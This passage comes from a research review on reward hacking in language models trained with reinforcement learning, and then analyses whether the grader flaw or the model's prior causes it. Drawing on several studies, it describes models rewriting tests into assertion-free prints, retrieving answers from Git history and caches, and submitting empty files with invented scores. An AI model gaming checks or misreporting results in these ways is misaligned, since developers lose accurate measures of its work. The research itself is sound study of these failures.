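A policy may also try the right kind of exploit immediately but fail because of a detail. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama 3.2 3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

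In many rollouts, the model rewrote the test function from the first training step. Most of these rewrites earned little reward because they contained real assertions that the model's own solution failed. After about 10 steps, the model mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems. After about 25 steps, it returned to rewriting tests, now replacing the assertions with print statements that could not fail, and this behavior became dominant. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases with five random seeds for each model.

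They call the first phase failed hacking. However, an honest habit of writing tests would produce the same behavior, since programmers routinely test their own code and a model trained on public code will often do so too. On that reading, the policy didn't need to inspect the grader to find the flaw. Its ordinary output already reached the flaw, and only the assertions kept the exploit from working.

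Wu and Tang suggest that the middle phase taught the models what an acceptable output looks like, which led to a better exploit. Selection could produce the same sequence even if the models learned no such thing. Training discourages rewrites with assertions, which pass less often than the average rollout, and reinforces rewrites that only print as soon as they appear, because they always pass. Counting both as one exploit hides the fact that models try the first kind often but with a low acceptance rate, while the second is rare at first but always accepted.

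Whether the models returned to hacking depended on how often honest solutions earned reward. When trained on easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer, did return to it. Wu and Tang also capped the number of correct rollouts that could count in each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to rewriting the tests.

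### Looking for the answer in the repository

Coding agents provide clearer examples of reasoned discovery. Developers often build training tasks from real software projects by restoring a project to its state before a known repair and asking the agent to write that repair. If they leave later commits (saved changes) in the project's Git history, the agent can look up the repair there. Even a perfect test suite would accept the recovered code, because the code is correct and the flaw is in the workspace.

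In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found such behaviour while training and evaluating 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of agent task. On one benchmark, models retrieved fixes from Git history. On tasks to build whole new features, they recovered the target code from leftover build folders, installation archives and package caches. In one early training run, models used recovered code in 12.3 percent of all attempts at the feature tasks and 42.8 percent of the rewarded ones. Those figures imply that attempts using recovered code earned a reward about five times as often as the others. Honest success was rare. Before training, a screening model had failed all eight of its attempts on about 83 percent of these tasks. The team removed the leaks they identified and protected the test files.

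Some models keep searching for an answer even when none is available. *Coding or Cheating?* gave nine models 20 tasks from large projects such as Linux, in a workspace with no network connection and no later commits. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. They searched the named branches first, then Git's internal storage for commits that no branch points to, and finally the whole disk. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged behaviour was a check of installed packages, which the paper describes as normal for that task.

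In one run, a DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that benchmarks often copy a repository and reset it to an earlier commit, so the fix might still be among Git's stored objects. The model then searched for orphaned commits, tested the network and looked for another copy of the source code. Each command is standard, but the plan combines knowledge of Git and of how people build benchmarks.

*Coding or Cheating?* argues that models learned this shortcut in earlier reinforcement learning environments that leaked their answers. The leaks that Zhang and colleagues found make this plausible, but the paper did not test the same models before their reinforcement learning. A capable model might instead work out the search from general knowledge. If the paper is right, behavior that looks like fresh reasoning in one environment is partly a habit learned in another.

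In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72 percent of their exploits, often presenting the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. One agent had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, inferred that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented scores. These models had already finished training, so the figure can't show how they found their first exploits.

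### Reinforcement learning changes the propensity it starts from

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the agent that submitted the empty file, had the highest exploit rate of the 13 models in the benchmark, at 13.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.0 to 18.5). DeepSeek-V3, built on the same pretrained model, had a rate of 0.6 percent (0.1 to 2.6). The intervals do not overlap, and R1-Zero hacked more than V3 in all four families of tasks.

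*Reward Hacking Benchmark* notes that R1-Zero and V3 differ in their whole post-training process, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while V3's later training centred on supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may therefore have raised R1-Zero's rate, or fine-tuning may have lowered V3's. Testing the pretrained model they share would help to separate these explanations, although without further training it might use the tools too poorly for a fair comparison.

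This ambiguity hardly matters for the claim that pretraining determines which exploits a model tries. Both models had the same pretraining, but one hacked about 23 times as often as the other, so the cause of the difference came after pretraining.

Reinforcement learning also does not always lead to a high exploit rate. According to the benchmark, it was one part of the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and neither model hacked on the standard tasks. On harder versions with the same openings for exploits, their rates rose to 1.8 and 1.2 percent, and every other model's rate rose too.

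Comparing saved versions of a model from a single run removes much of the ambiguity. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They measured reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour.

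A model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers act alike whenever the grader and developers agree. To tell these models apart, Højmark and colleagues used synthetic documents in which the grader and developers disagree. They trained one copy of each version on documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate them. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

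| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards completion" | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards honesty" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Later in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar trend appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, while their behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and all the versions came from one run.

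This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can change what a policy responds to, but following a grader's supposed preference about quotation marks is not an exploit. Learning to exploit one grader can also make a policy more responsive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues compared GPT-OSS 120B with a version trained to hack, and found that the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the trained version.

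### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further reinforcement learning, because following the grader is rewarded in many environments. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), the framework from Apollo Research and its collaborators, makes the related prediction that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

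In a run of 76,800 rollouts in one environment, an exploit that the policy tries once in 10,000 rollouts and that always works would earn about eight rewards. If the same rollouts were spread over 256 environments, each with a different flaw and its own equally rare exploit, each exploit would earn an average of 0.03 rewards, and most would never appear. A habit of inspecting the grader and adapting to it, equally rare but successful in every environment, would still earn about eight rewards in total, all reinforcing the same habit.

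The calculation assumes that such a habit works in every environment and that rewards for different exploits don't reinforce one another. Real training falls somewhere between these extremes. Deng and colleagues, for example, used a simulator to estimate that a hack on one prompt encourages hacking on others. The toy model in *Physics of RL* supports the general point, but neither it nor the o3 results show what happens when researchers vary only the diversity of training.

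A variety of exploits also can't strengthen a habit that the policy never shows. The Qwen 3 models in EleutherAI's first study hardly learned to hack without being asked, despite the variety of exploits, possibly because they examined their graders too rarely for training to reinforce the habit.

### What pretraining leaves open

Pretraining does not determine which exploits a policy tries, even when the grader stays the same. A later stage of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* shows this most clearly. At about step 180, when the policy hacked in 40 percent of rollouts, the researchers switched to a sound grader. Hacking fell to 3 percent, but the policy could still explain the exploits almost as well as before. After 80 steps they restored the flawed grader, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Pretraining and the flawed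 grader were the same both times, but the policy's history of reinforcement learning differed.

The researchers also trained other copies of the same policy with two of the three grader flaws repaired. Hacking moved to whichever exploit still worked and reached between 49 and 61 percent within 60 steps. The policy's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. The prior at step 180 made all three exploits reachable, and the grader determined which the policy adopted.

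Pretraining gives a policy coding habits that sometimes trigger a grader flaw by accident, and much of the skill needed to find one deliberately, but these do not amount to a list of exploits. Sampling the starting policy for known exploits works best for simple exploits in short runs, such as the 300-step experiments of Lyu and colleagues. In a long run with capable agents, developers would have to repeat the sampling during training and measure how well the policy can predict the grader, as well as how often it cheats.

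## What it means to blame the flaw or the prior

When a model learns to cheat its grader, developers may blame the grader, the model's earlier training or the settings of the run. Researchers have defended each choice with good evidence. Some of their disagreement is about facts, but more of it comes from using the word "cause" in different ways. It can mean a condition the cheating required, a difference from other runs, the thing to fix, or the people responsible for the result.

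### Specification, disposition and dynamics

Many researchers describe reward hacking as a specification failure. The designers wrote a reward for something slightly different from what they wanted, and the model learned what the reward specified. The title of OpenAI's report on the boat race, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, places the fault in the reward. Khalifa and colleagues state this view strongly when they contrast reward hacking with scheming, in which a model pursues goals that conflict with its designers' intent. They write that reward hacking needs no hidden agenda, "only a loophole", so it can develop in a model that otherwise behaves well. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also treat misspecified objectives as a recurring pattern of failure, but they do not claim that everything they review has one settled cause.

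Blaming the flaw in the grader is attractive mainly because it explains very different cases. The boat-racing agent and a language model that rewrites its tests have almost nothing in common except that both are rewarded for the wrong thing. A sound grader also protects against every model, including future ones.

Other researchers describe hacking as a disposition that a model brings with it. Khalifa and colleagues fit this group because they conclude that fine-tuning "injects reward hacking priors". Their best evidence comes from HumanEval, on which the models were not trained and so had no flawed reward to follow. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that looked like exploits rose from 3 percent in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38 percent after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the number puzzles. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it rose from 4 to 41 percent. A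 language model labelled the solutions, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

But a disposition can also come from a flawed grader. Qwen3-8B's rate of cheating on HumanEval was only 3 percent after fine-tuning and reached 17 percent after reinforcement learning, so most of the tendency developed while a flawed test was rewarding it. *Coding or Cheating?* also combines the two accounts by tracing models' searches for leaked answers to leaky environments earlier in their training.

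Prime Intellect takes a third position, that reward hacking is "a dynamics problem". It accepts that the specification account is partly true but objects that it offers developers little advice beyond writing better rewards. On its view, each comparison between rollouts carries little information, and the honest task and the exploit compete for influence over the update. The exploit wins when the honest task gives the policy nothing to improve on. This explains why the same flaw can lead to hacking early, late or not at all in a run. It also gives developers something to adjust, task difficulty, even if they don't know which flaw the policy will find.

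One of Prime Intellect's observations supports this view less than it seems to. In every run that led to hacking, the variance of the "silver" bonus between rollouts peaked within two steps of the point where hacking took off, and Prime Intellect treats this peak as the mechanism behind hacking. But it defines takeoff as the step where half of the responses contain the word, and the variance of any yes-or-no reward, p(1 − p), is largest when p, the share of responses that earn the reward, is one half. The peak would therefore coincide with takeoff whatever had made the word more common.

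The three accounts are less opposed than their slogans make them sound. Khalifa and colleagues use two of them in one paper. Prime Intellect calls its view complementary to the specification account, and its conditions for hacking include a starting policy that sometimes produces the exploit.

### What "cause" can mean

*The causes of variation in learning and behavior* draws a comparison with fire, which needs oxygen, fuel and a source of ignition. An investigator at a burnt building looks for the source of ignition, perhaps a short circuit, because oxygen and fuel are almost always present. A city official who wants fewer fires may reduce the storage of paper, even though fires can start without it, or promote sprinklers. Both can be right about the same fire, because the investigator is explaining how it started and the official is trying to make fires less common.

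"What caused the hacking?" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean what was necessary for the hacking, why it happened in one run and not another, what would be easiest to change, or who is responsible. Philosophers and epidemiologists have long distinguished some of these meanings. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, separate explaining how an outcome came about from choosing an intervention, and argue that both uses of "cause" are necessary.

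### Removing either factor from Countdown-Code

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct allows a direct test of what was necessary, because Khalifa and colleagues trained it against the same flawed grader with and without about 190 hacks in its fine-tuning data. Adding a sound grader, one that checks each answer against the original puzzle, gives four combinations. The table shows the share of puzzles on which the trained model would hack:

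| | Hacks in the fine-tuning data | No hacks in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts tampered files | 96.3% | About 0% |
| Grader checks the original puzzle | 0% by definition | 0% by definition |

The top row comes from experiments. The bottom row follows from the definition of a hack as a response that passes without solving the original puzzle. If the reward requires solving that puzzle, a hack cannot earn it.

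A model that had imitated o4-mini's hacks might keep rewriting `test.py` for some time without getting any reward, so the zeros in the bottom row don't mean that the model would stop trying. Training would discourage these attempts only in groups where another rollout succeeded. Testing this would require running the two missing combinations, with several random seeds each, and counting attempts as well as rewarded hacks.

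The bottom row also assumes a complete repair. Protecting `test.py` alone would leave a policy free to change the target in `solution.py`.

In the table, removing the flaw eliminates all the hacking, and so does removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data. By that measure, the flaw accounts for 100 percent of the hacking and the prior for about 100 percent. The total is about 200 percent because each hack needed both factors and is counted under both.

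Epidemiologists have a standard model for such cases, which Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976, according to Pearce and Vandenbroucke. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together produce the outcome, and each condition is a component cause. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates the model with invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people a year: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for smokers, 3 for drinkers and 12 for people who do both. Among people who do both, giving up smoking would prevent 9 of every 12 cases, or 75 percent, and giving up alcohol would prevent 8, or 67 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because cases that need both causes count towards each.

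Overlooking this overlap can lead to a bad argument. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute over an unpublished paper from the 1970s that attributed as much as 40 percent of cancer to exposures at work. Critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet and alcohol and objected that too little cancer was left to attribute to work. But the sum of such shares has no upper limit, so a large share for one cause doesn't limit the shares for others. Similarly, evidence that flawed graders account for nearly all reward hacking would not show how much pretraining matters.

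The flaw and the planted hacks were not sufficient either. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked even with both, so Qwen2.5-7B must have met some further condition that Llama did not. The planted hacks were also not necessary for every model, since Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack without them. The right-hand column of the table therefore describes one model without one particular addition to its prior, under one training recipe, rather than a model with no prior for hacking.

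### Why a fifty-fifty split measures nothing

The shares can be made to add up to 100 percent with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Here, whichever factor is added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 96 percentage points, so the flaw and the prior each get an average of 48, or half the total.

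The rule would give the same even split for any two factors that produce a result only together, such as a lock and its key. The split is even because the table is symmetric, so it would be the same whether the exploit spread in 20 steps or 2,000, and whether the policy found it by accident or by reasoning.

The split also depends on how finely one lists the causes. Suppose the model could learn from the planted hacks only because pretraining had taught it to write Python. Counting pretraining and fine-tuning separately gives three necessary factors, each with a third of the share. The flaw's share falls from a half to a third, although the grader and the training run are the same.

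The biologist Richard Lewontin explained the underlying problem in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), an article about genes and environment. If two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks. But when one man prepares the mortar and the other does the laying, comparing the amount of mortar with the number of bricks tells us nothing about who built how much of the wall. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a related contrast in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). When gravity and an electrical force act on the same particle, we can calculate how much each contributes to the total force, but we can't divide a plant's height between its genes and its soil in the same way.

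Reward hacks can be divided into shares when a researcher can assign each hack to exactly one type. For example, if a policy edits the tests in 30 percent of its rollouts and hardcodes the outputs in another 20 percent, then test editing makes up 60 percent of its hacks. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, point out that a partition is useful only if its categories are mutually exclusive. "Hacks due to the grader" and "hacks due to the model" are not, because the same hack belongs in both.

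### Explained variance depends on what varies

Researchers can still ask why some runs lead to hacking and others don't. A common approach is to measure explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes associated with variation in a given factor. Lewontin's main objection is that the result depends on which genes and environments are common in the population studied, so it may not hold in another.

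Rothman and Greenland give an example from farming. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks, but only if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn sees the trait in one strain only and concludes that it is genetic. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, concludes that the trait comes from the diet. Both farmers correctly describe their own farms.

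Experiments on reward hacking have the same two designs. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models against one flawed grader, and two of them learned to hack. Since the grader was the same in every run, it can explain none of the difference, and the model looks decisive. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against two judges, which makes the judge look decisive, though only for some of the policies:

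| Judge | Policy version 0 | Policy version 1 | Policy version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned judge | Exploited | Exploited | Exploited |
| Original judge | Not exploited | Exploited | Not exploited |

A researcher who had trained only version 0 would have found that exploitation depended entirely on the judge, while one who had trained only version 1 would have found that the judge had no effect. If we score exploitation as 1 and its absence as 0, and weight the six runs equally, the judge explains half of the variance, the policy version a quarter, and the interaction between them the remaining quarter. Each combination of judge and version was run only once, so chance could account for part of any of these figures.

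The Countdown-Code results show how far such percentages can move. Suppose that hacking reaches 96 percent when a run has both the flaw and the planted prior and is zero otherwise, and that the two factors occur independently. Let a be the share of runs with the flaw and b the share with the prior. The variance then divides as follows:

prior: a(1 − b)/(1 − ab)

flaw: b(1 − a)/(1 − ab)

interaction: (1 − a)(1 − b)/(1 − ab)

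| Runs with the flaw | Runs with the prior | Explained by the prior | Explained by the flaw | Explained by the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 89% | 10% |

Hacking develops the same way in every row. The rows differ only in their mixture of runs, and the rarer factor gets most of the credit.

A factor that explains almost none of the variance may still be the best one to change. People with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, cannot properly process phenylalanine, an amino acid found in most diets, and this can cause severe intellectual disability. As Pearce and Vandenbroucke explain, nearly everyone eats phenylalanine but few people carry the relevant genes, so genes account for virtually all the variation in who develops the disease. Doctors can't change the genes, so they prevent the disability with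 a low-phenylalanine diet. Wensink and colleagues imagine a planet where everyone carries the mutation but only some people eat phenylalanine, so diet would explain all the variation in the disease.

If nearly every coding environment has some exploitable flaw, but only a few models are inclined to exploit it, differences between models will explain most of the hacking that developers see. Repairing every grader would still eliminate all the hacking in this situation, which is shown in the top row of the table.

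Explained variance is a better guide when effects are additive. Lewontin allows that the analysis reflects how the causes work if the differences between genotypes are the same in every environment. The effects in Countdown-Code are far from additive, since the hacks in the fine-tuning data raised hacking by 96 points with one grader and could not have raised it at all with the other. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) goes further than Lewontin, arguing that the method is badly suited to comparing causes even across whole populations.

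Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction instead, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The equivalent here would be to train many models against many graders and publish the hacking rate for each pair. Eight models, six graders and five random seeds would take 240 runs, fewer than the 325 Deng and colleagues ran. Anyone could then calculate how much of the variance each factor explains in the mix of models and graders they care about.

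Even a complete table of this kind would not show which part of a model's history matters. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for blurring the difference between an observed effect and the measurable factors behind it. Qwen2.5-3B hacks and Llama 3.1 8B doesn't, but this is only an observation about two models. Identifying a factor took a separate experiment, which found that removing 190 examples prevents hacking.

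### Is the flaw the real cause?

Defenders of the specification account can object that this treats the flaw and the prior too equally. Without a flaw, no hack earns a reward, whatever the model's history. The flaw then seems like the real cause, with pretraining, fine-tuning and the training recipe as background conditions that affect how quickly it takes effect.

According to the Institute of Medicine's *Genes, Behavior, and the Social Environment* (2006), geneticists similarly tend to treat the gene as the defining cause and everything else as secondary, while epidemiologists treat genes as one kind of exposure among others. Rothman and Greenland suggest that one reason people pick out a single cause is that it is usually the last thing to change. We say that a switch turns on a light, for example, and forget the wiring until it fails. An engineer who writes a new grader for an existing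 model will naturally blame the grader, and one who tries a new model in an old environment will blame the model.

Reward hacking requires both a flaw and a prior that leads the model to it, and most of the models in Countdown-Code did not exploit the flaw. Wensink and colleagues reject a similar argument, that the predator is the main cause of a death by predation because no such death can happen without one. Such a death also requires prey, and they conclude that there is no "most causative cause".

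The objection is right that the two differ in practice. Developers know how to build a nearly perfect grader for some tasks, such as the arithmetic in Countdown-Code, but nobody knows how to build a capable policy that would never try any exploit. A repaired grader also works for the next model, while clean fine-tuning data helps only the models trained on it. These are good reasons to change the grader first. They do not make the flaw more necessary than the prior, and they are weaker when nobody can build a sound grader, as is often the case for open-ended writing.

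Flaws also differ in how much their exploitation depends on the prior. Researchers can measure how broad a flaw is by the share of models that come to exploit it under a standard recipe, and how strong a model's tendency to exploit flaws is by the share of flawed graders it comes to exploit. Unlike the Shapley shares, these two figures could both be high or both be low.

### When the flaw and the prior share a source

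So far the two factors have varied separately because experimenters arranged for them to. Lyu and colleagues warn that outside a controlled setting they can vary together, for example if a judge accepts a format that the policy already tends to use. This could easily happen when a developer uses related models as policy and judge.

The link is stronger in Countdown-Code, where the same flawed test also selected the fine-tuning data. The prior in the left-hand column is therefore partly a product of the flaw in the top row. A developer who had found the flaw at the start and repaired the test everywhere would have moved from the top left of the table to the bottom right in one step, and it would make little sense to ask which of the two changes was responsible for the result.

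At every stage of training, back to pretraining, hacking requires both a flaw and a prior that makes exploiting it possible, so tracing the causes back in time doesn't show that the flaw is to blame rather than the prior. Even if o4-mini's hacks began with a leaky grader in its own training, o4-mini must already have had a prior that gave it some chance of exploiting that grader.

Lewontin describes similar links in biology. A heat-sensitive animal may seek out cooler places, so its genes affect its environment. People may also treat someone differently because of an inherited trait. If employers discriminate by skin colour, the genes for skin colour will be associated with income, and economic success will appear heritable in a standard analysis.

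Developers, too, respond to the models they train. If they patch the graders of any model that hacks a lot, the models most inclined to hack will face the fewest flaws, and a survey of finished runs will understate the prior's importance. If a careless company uses flawed graders for years, its models may inherit a tendency to hack and then train against more flawed graders. In the extreme case, every run has both a flawed grader and a prior inclined to hack, or has neither. Either factor then explains all of the variance, and no statistical method can separate them. Separating them requires runs with only one factor, which someone has to create, as Khalifa and colleagues did when they removed the hacks and kept the flawed grader.

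### The cheapest thing to change

Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies for hacking in the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had imitated o4-mini. One remedy reduced the reward for a hack without changing the prior. An honest solution still received a reward of 1, but a hack received 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the penalty. With the smallest penalty, a hack still received far more than an honest failure. All the remedies kept hacking below 20 percent, and larger penalties worked better. Honest performance kept improving under the penalties, and hacking on HumanEval also fell, from 38 percent to as little as 15 percent.

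Instructions in the prompt suppressed hacking faster but also reduced honest solutions. A strict prohibition on changing the tests reduced the share of puzzles solved honestly to zero, and a milder one left it near 40 percent. Removing the hacks before fine-tuning gave the best honest performance.

The filter is applied once, while penalties require a check on every rollout. That check can be simple. Every hack in Countdown-Code changes a file that the model should have left alone, so comparing the files before and after is enough to detect it, even if the right answer is unknown. Khalifa and colleagues therefore recommend filtering where a single round of checking is feasible and penalties elsewhere.

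The ranking may not carry over to other tasks. In Countdown-Code, the cheapest remedy is probably to use the exact check as the grader. In ordinary software, comparing files would miss hardcoded outputs, which require no tampering, and would wrongly flag a programmer who updated a test for good reason. Using moderately difficult tasks, as Prime Intellect suggests, requires neither kind of check, but in its experiments this delayed hacking without preventing it. A fair comparison would give each remedy the same budget of money and engineering time on a realistic task, then measure how much hacking remained and how much honest performance was lost.

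### Who is responsible

Several companies may contribute to a single hack. One may supply the teacher model, another may collect and filter its solutions, a third may write the grader, and a fourth may combine them in a training run. If every contribution was necessary, each company can truthfully say that the hack would not have happened without the others.

In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld examines whether courts could divide legal responsibility by comparing causes, starting with the many things it can mean to call one cause more important than another. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) proposes basing partial responsibility on partial causal contribution. Any such scheme needs a way to measure the contributions, which the Countdown-Code table doesn't provide. Dividing responsibility equally would treat a company that had documented a weakness in its data the same as one that had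 concealed it.

Responsibility usually depends on further facts, such as what each party knew, what it could have found out with reasonable effort and what it had promised to check. Experiments can help to establish what a company could have foreseen, though they can't settle what it ought to have done. For example, researchers could give engineers the information that each party had before training and ask them to predict whether the model would hack, and how.

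In Countdown-Code, each party could have found a warning sign. About 1.2 percent of the filtered solutions were hacks, so a person who read 250 of them at random would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Whoever wrote the grader could have seen from the prompt that the model was allowed to rewrite its own test. The team running the training could have sampled the starting policy. Lyu and colleagues needed only about 5 percent as many responses per set of problems for such sampling as for one training run. These checks take so little work that it is harder for any party to excuse itself by pointing to another's mistake.
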